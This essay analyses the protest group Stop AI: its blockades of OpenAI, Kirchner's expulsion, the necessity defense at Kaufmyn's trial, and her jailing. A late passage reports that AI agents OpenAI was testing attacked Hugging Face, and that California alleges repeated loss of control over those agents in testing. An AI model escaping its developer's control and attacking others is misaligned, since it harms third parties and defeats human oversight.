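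Hall wanted to change the emphasis. Morgan reports that he told The Daily Californian he felt obliged to warn people, but thought that badly frightened people "just kind of shut down," because daily life goes on regardless. Kaufmyn said, "We don't want the message to be all doom," and described AI skepticism as a big tent that includes people worried about autonomous weapons, surveillance, resource use and lost jobs as well as extinction.

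This was the members' untested impression, though it fits research that casts doubt on whether warnings of extinction can mobilize people. Polling also suggests that the wider message has a large audience. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026), 70% of American adults believed AI would lead to job losses and 55% thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

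The wider message fits less well with the rest of Stop AI's program. Someone who fears losing a job might be content with labor protections and not want a permanent ban. Surveillance and electricity use are also weaker justifications for chaining a door shut than the death of everyone on Earth. Stop AI's members had not become less afraid of extinction. In November 2025, Kaufmyn still spoke of a credible risk of it "within the next one to three years."

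The tone of the group's events changed. KALW describes a protest outside OpenAI before the split where members dressed as robots and as grim reapers whose scythes read "Stop AI" in dripping blood. Kirchner shouted that anyone guilty of trying to build superintelligence should stand trial for the attempted murder of everybody on Earth. The group's last public event of 2025 was a lantern vigil at City Hall, where members prayed for every human life, including those of AI company employees.

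### The break with Sam Kirchner

Kirchner apparently saw the new message as a retreat. According to Morgan, Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting in November 2025, came back later and asked for access to the group's money. Hall refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner then struck him several times in the head and told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me." Kirchner later apologized but disappeared without giving a public account of what happened.

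Stop AI announced in a statement, reprinted by Techdirt, that it had expelled Kirchner and told the police he might be a danger to AI developers. Hall had feared that Kirchner might get a weapon. Members were in touch with him until the evening of November 20 and did not believe he had a weapon or posed an immediate threat. The next morning they found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty. They alerted security at the major AI companies but said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner missed a court hearing the same day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

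OpenAI told its San Francisco employees that Friday to stay inside. WIRED reported that police had received a 911 call shortly before 11 a.m. about a man who allegedly intended to harm people near the company's offices. OpenAI advised employees to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo, though a senior member of its security team saw no sign of an active threat. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people." No attack was reported, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

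People who knew Kirchner said he was under great strain and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Hall had told KALW in October that the housemates argued and fought, partly from stress. None of the core members had a day job, and they worked for the cause full time.

PauseAI US quickly distanced itself from Stop AI. In a statement that a forum post reproduced alongside WIRED's report, it condemned threats of violence, called Stop AI "a completely separate organization" and said the two had never worked together. It acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner at OpenAI in February 2024, before Stop AI existed. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. It vets protest signs, rejects images that could suggest violence, such as blood, and assigns someone to keep the sidewalk clear.

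City Journal argued that Stop AI's ideology could give a violent fixation a moral rationale, but praised the group for publicizing Kirchner's disappearance and alerting the police. Weiss-Blatt blames the rhetoric of imminent extinction, and quotes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if AGI developers were treated with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head." Such language undercuts a group's professions of nonviolence, but this is a criticism of what activists say about AI, and it would apply equally to a group that talked the same way and held only lawful marches.

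The lockdown disrupted a working day at OpenAI, which the Saturday blockade had not done, and it made Stop AI much better known. But fear of one man caused the lockdown, so neither the publicity nor any damage the threat did to the movement's reputation shows whether blockades work. The public may not separate the threat from the blockades, since Kirchner had helped found the group and had led its protests at the same company.

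### Questions after the attack on Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, an attacker tried to firebomb Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas college student, who allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn down the building. He pleaded not guilty to charges including attempted murder, and his lawyers attribute his actions to an acute mental health crisis.

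Reporters soon questioned both protest groups because the suspect had visited their online forums. Both groups condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him on its server over two years, none with an explicit call to violence. Stop AI wrote that he had introduced himself on its public forum several months before the attack, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, received a firm yes and stopped posting.

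Elmore, who was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, told Goldman that PauseAI US was "being really smeared." The group had publicly disagreed with Stop AI for years and had strict rules of its own, but neither had protected it from the association. Critics of radical tactics predict this kind of harm to moderates, but the cause here was an outsider's alleged attempt at murder, and the suspect had a longer history on PauseAI's server than on Stop AI's forum.

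Valerie Sizemore, by then one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack. She thought the attack made their organizing more important, "to give people something other than violence to do."

Sizemore's claim is hard to test, because nobody can count the people who would have turned violent without a protest to join. The two known cases give it little support. The suspect stopped posting after the warning, and Kirchner had organized nonviolent protests for more than a year before he allegedly renounced nonviolence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, offers some support for her view. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on such groups merely for existing, and that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behavior. If so, nonviolent protest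 works better as an outlet when someone responds to it, and OpenAI had so far done little in response to Stop AI except call the police.

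## The necessity defense, the trial and the jail sentence

OpenAI's decision to call the police led to a criminal trial, which Stop AI had wanted from the start so that it could plead necessity. In its notice for a trial that was to begin on January 6, 2025, Stop AI argued that the blockades were justified because "OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone." California law requires a defendant who pleads necessity to prove much more than that.

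### What the defendant has to prove

Judges in California have a standard instruction for explaining the defense to a jury. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant is not guilty if all six of these things are true:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
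3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The defendant has to show that each element of the necessity defense is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If one element fails, so does the defense. The judge has to instruct the jury on necessity only if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it proved, so a protester can go through an entire trial without the jury ever considering the defense.

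The first difficulty in defending a blockade of OpenAI as necessary is showing that there was an emergency. The California Supreme Court requires evidence of the "imminence of greater harm that the illegal act seeks to prevent," in a passage quoted by the legal research service Alexi. Kaufmyn feared extinction within one to three years. Stop AI could reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster, since people might be unable to shut down a superintelligence once it existed. That is a sensible way to think about risk, but it extends "emergency" well beyond its usual meaning.

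Ellen, who doubted that AGI was even a year away, based the defense on harm OpenAI was already doing. This avoids the dispute over timing but makes other parts of the defense harder to prove. People being harmed by a company now can often sue it or complain to a regulator. And chaining an office door doesn't interrupt ChatGPT, which runs in data centers elsewhere.

The second item is probably the hardest to satisfy. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway CA3* quotes a test from an earlier case, under which the danger must leave no time to go to the authorities, or going to them must be futile. Stop AI's members had years to petition and campaign, so they would have to argue futility. But their plan assumed the government would eventually impose a ban if enough people demanded one, and a campaign that is slow and likely to fail is not necessarily futile in the legal sense.

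Proportion is much easier to show. A peaceful sit-in at a closed building endangers almost nobody, although a prosecutor might point out that a chained door is a fire hazard. The protesters' sincerity is also hard to doubt, and they did not create the technology they feared. A reasonable person could share their fear. Stop AI's members often cite Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, who according to KQED has put the chance that AI could "wipe us out" at 20%. But under the instruction, a reasonable person must also have thought the *act* necessary, and someone could accept Hinton's figure and still see no way that chaining a door would lower it.

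### Preventing harm or sending a message

The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, an instruction for federal trials in the western states, explicitly requires defendants to have reasonably anticipated that their conduct would prevent the harm. California's wording is less direct, but it still requires the act to be "necessary to prevent" the harm.

The Judicial Council's notes include a 1998 case in which an appeals court held that the jury should have heard the necessity instruction. The defendant was a homeless man who had broken an ordinance against sleeping in parks. Lack of sleep was arguably a significant evil, he couldn't afford a legal place to sleep, and sleeping in the park solved the problem directly.

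Chaining OpenAI's doors on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, could prevent harm only if bystanders heard of the protest, came to support a ban and persuaded the government to pass one. This argument for blockades as a way to persuade the public undermines the claim of necessity, because the protesters could have persuaded people legally from the sidewalk. KQED reports that the defendants readily admitted blocking the company's business and said they were going to court to raise awareness.

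The three obstructions in 2024 fit the defense somewhat better, because they took place on weekdays and might have kept employees from working. But Kirchner and Reichstadter faced the charges from those obstructions, while Kaufmyn's trial concerned only the Saturday protest.

In *People v. Garziano* (1991), a California appeals court held that demonstrators at an abortion clinic could not use the necessity defense because they were interfering with other people's exercise of a constitutional right, according to the Judicial Council's notes. The ruling would not necessarily bar Stop AI from using the defense, since there is no obvious constitutional right to train an AI model.

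A federal case from the same year, *United States v. Schoon*, is a bigger obstacle in principle. Protesters had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, over American policy in El Salvador. The Ninth Circuit held that the necessity defense is never available for indirect civil disobedience, in which people break a law they don't object to in order to oppose something else. Stop AI's blockade fits that description, because the group doesn't object to trespass law. The decision doesn't bind California's courts, and Stop AI could answer that it was obstructing the company it wanted to stop, but that answer is less convincing because the company was closed at the time.

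### The Altman subpoena

The defense had subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify, serving him onstage in November 2025. Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to whichever judge would preside over the trial, and a judge quashed the subpoena in December. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

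Altman's testimony could have helped with one part of the defense, the claim that Kaufmyn's fear of AI was reasonable. At the press conference before her trial, she cited his remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us." A protester's fear is harder to call unreasonable when the head of the company has said that. But Altman could not have shown that she lacked a legal alternative, and his remark was already public.

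David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told the same press conference that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads." The necessity defense suits a threat like a gun to the head, which is immediate and leaves no time to call anyone. The defendants had to convince a court that AI posed a threat that immediate in February 2025.

### The verdict

Kaufmyn's trial was scheduled for December 5, 2025, but the court moved it to January 29, and she went before a jury later in 2026. She was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She faced up to a year in jail, expected about 30 days, and said she was "really just focused on getting the message out."

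On June 9, the San Francisco District Attorney announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues." If Mishaan is right, Kaufmyn won the only part of her case that she did because the blockade was a form of expression.

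The jury may not have considered the necessity defense. Before the trial, Kaufmyn spoke as though the judge had yet to decide whether to allow it. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jurors were not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law, which implies that the judge let them consider the defense. But ynet was drawing on American and British reports, and "not convinced" may be a loose description of a guilty verdict.

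There is better evidence that the jury heard something about the risks of AI. Kaufmyn said she was surprised by the verdict "given the testimony we had" from Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, who appeared as an expert witness. A judge probably wouldn't admit an AI researcher's testimony in a trespassing case unless the danger of AI was relevant to the defense. But it is unclear what Russell told the jury, including whether he discussed extinction. A few weeks earlier, in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI, a federal judge in Oakland had ruled that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). That ruling did not apply to Kaufmyn's case.

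Stop AI had said that the trial would be the first time "a jury of normal people" was asked about the extinction threat. If the jurors considered necessity, the conviction counts against the group's legal strategy, because California requires a unanimous verdict in a criminal trial and one juror who firmly accepted the defense could have prevented it.

The verdict is much weaker evidence of what the jurors thought of AI. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called it a "resounding message" against the idea that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn said it made her "disappointed in humans." Both read too much into it, because even a juror convinced that AI might kill everyone would have had to convict if Kaufmyn could have protested legally from the sidewalk.

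The outcomes of the cases against the founders are unknown. Reichstadter was out of jail by the time Kaufmyn's trial began and spoke at the press conference beforehand, but Kirchner was still missing. Kaufmyn was the first member to be tried in the city, so neither man's case had reached a jury by then.

### Seven days in jail

Judge Begert's court sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, because California credits prisoners with two days for each day in custody. She could pay off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Ellen had hoped that a trial would give the group legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances, but the court ordered Kaufmyn, one of the group's leading organizers, to stay at least 20 yards away from the company's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order.

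The sentence was light for San Francisco. Pro-Palestinian protesters who had blocked the Golden Gate Bridge received 30 days in August 2026 (David, 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Palestine protesters were looking at over 5 years*), and their supporters had reason to regard that as a win. The difference is not surprising, since a blocked bridge traps thousands of drivers.

Kaufmyn was undeterred, but she told Gazetteer SF that the group had already begun turning from AI executives to the city's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies." She hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from her years as a labor organizer and who had once attended her divorce party. This is ordinary lobbying, and a prosecutor could cite it as a strong example of a legal alternative.

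### "First person jailed"

In November 2025, just after the subpoena, activists and reporters gathered on the courthouse steps to hear Reichstadter (KALW, 2025). By the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, only Gazetteer SF came to the press conference. The conviction got some regional coverage, including Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026).

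The jailing got far more press coverage. When Kaufmyn reported to the jail on August 14, the day after her 69th birthday, she had coffee and doughnuts ready for a send-off at the courthouse. The San Francisco Standard profiled her that day in *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI* (Shugerman, 2026). Within a week, IBTimes UK had covered the story in Britain (*Regain Your Humanity*, 2026), as had ynet in Israel and Al Bawaba elsewhere in the Middle East (*First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69*, 2026).

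Some of this coverage repeated a single story. Al Bawaba and ynet embedded the same social media post, which quoted an earlier article about Kaufmyn. The story's appeal would also be hard to repeat, because nearly every outlet led with the claim that Kaufmyn was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting AI. That claim isn't quite right. Reichstadter had spent time in the same county's jail the previous December after protesting at OpenAI, though Kaufmyn appears to have been the first to serve a sentence.

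Jail did give Kaufmyn a national audience. She spoke by telephone on *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, a segment of the American news program Democracy Now!, about the risk that AI "may kill all of us," then at greater length about the war in Gaza, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. She also said the companies' chief executives don't care about the danger because they expect to be "uploaded and made immortal." The rest of the segment went to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers on the risks of AI. Leahy asked viewers to contact their representatives and called for making it a crime to create superintelligence. So a lawful group got most of the airtime in a segment that opened with Kaufmyn's arrest, although the program might have invited Leahy anyway.

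This is the best evidence that Stop AI's lawbreaking could bring its cause to a wide audience, and it partly supports the prediction that punishment helps a movement. Punishment brought attention that the blockade and the trial had not. But Hallam argued that overreaction by the authorities wins sympathy, and a week in jail after a jury trial is not an obvious overreaction. Some people did see it as one. Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, condemned the imprisonment on behalf of a human rights group and reported that supporters were calling Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk." Parks, however, was arrested for breaking the segregation rules she was protesting against, which made the injustice visible in the arrest itself, whereas people have to be worried about AI already to see an injustice in Kaufmyn's arrest.

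Nobody appears to have polled the public about the coverage, so its effect on opinion is unknown. There is also no sign that it brought Stop AI many new recruits.

### Support for regulation, and what else was happening

Public concern about AI rose sharply before Stop AI existed. In 2022, the Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so it did not rise over the period in which Stop AI carried out its blockades. Pew's question measures concern, not support for any particular law, and a small group could hardly have moved a national average anyway. But anyone who credits the blockades with changing national opinion would need evidence that it changed.

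There were signs of stronger demand for regulation in 2026, though they came more from politics and organizing than from polls. By April, Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) described a broad hostility to AI that had been building for years, and attributed it to worries such as automation and environmental damage. In August, Khan reports, more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers called for international coordination to slow the most advanced AI. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development, and in September he announced his bill to ban superintelligence. These signs come from people who were organized or already in office, and they do not establish how far the general public had moved.

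The blockades probably didn't cause this shift. The last one took place about a year and a half before Sanders's bill, and much bigger events happened in between. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and had missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). When Sanders called for a pause in August, Khan reports, he argued that recent incidents and the potential for misuse, including biological threats, suggested that AI might have crossed a safety threshold. His argument is direct evidence of what persuaded him, or at least of what he thought would persuade others.

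People inside the industry were also warning about AI. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. By October, his warnings had reached the mainstream press. IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) covered them alongside the comedian's attack on President Trump's voluntary safety accord. Coxon made much the same claim as Stop AI, but he had an insider's credibility and no arrest to distract from his message.

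Other activists also used disruptive protest, but for different reasons. In Washington that summer, more than 30 student activists occupied a building that housed an OpenAI lobbying office, and police arrested 13 of them. They complained about jobs, water use and political influence. Khan mentions no connection to Stop AI, and occupying a building is an old student tactic, though Stop AI's example may have encouraged them.

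Lawful protest also grew. On October 20, 2026, activists in 50 American cities and on college campuses held a "Freeze AI Now" walkout to demand a pause while Congress sets rules. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions had launched that August. Signs outside OpenAI's San Francisco office included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers." About two dozen people came, roughly as many as had stood with Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall. Staying within the law did not draw a bigger crowd to OpenAI's office, but Irreplaceable's allies could hold rallies in 49 other places on the same day.
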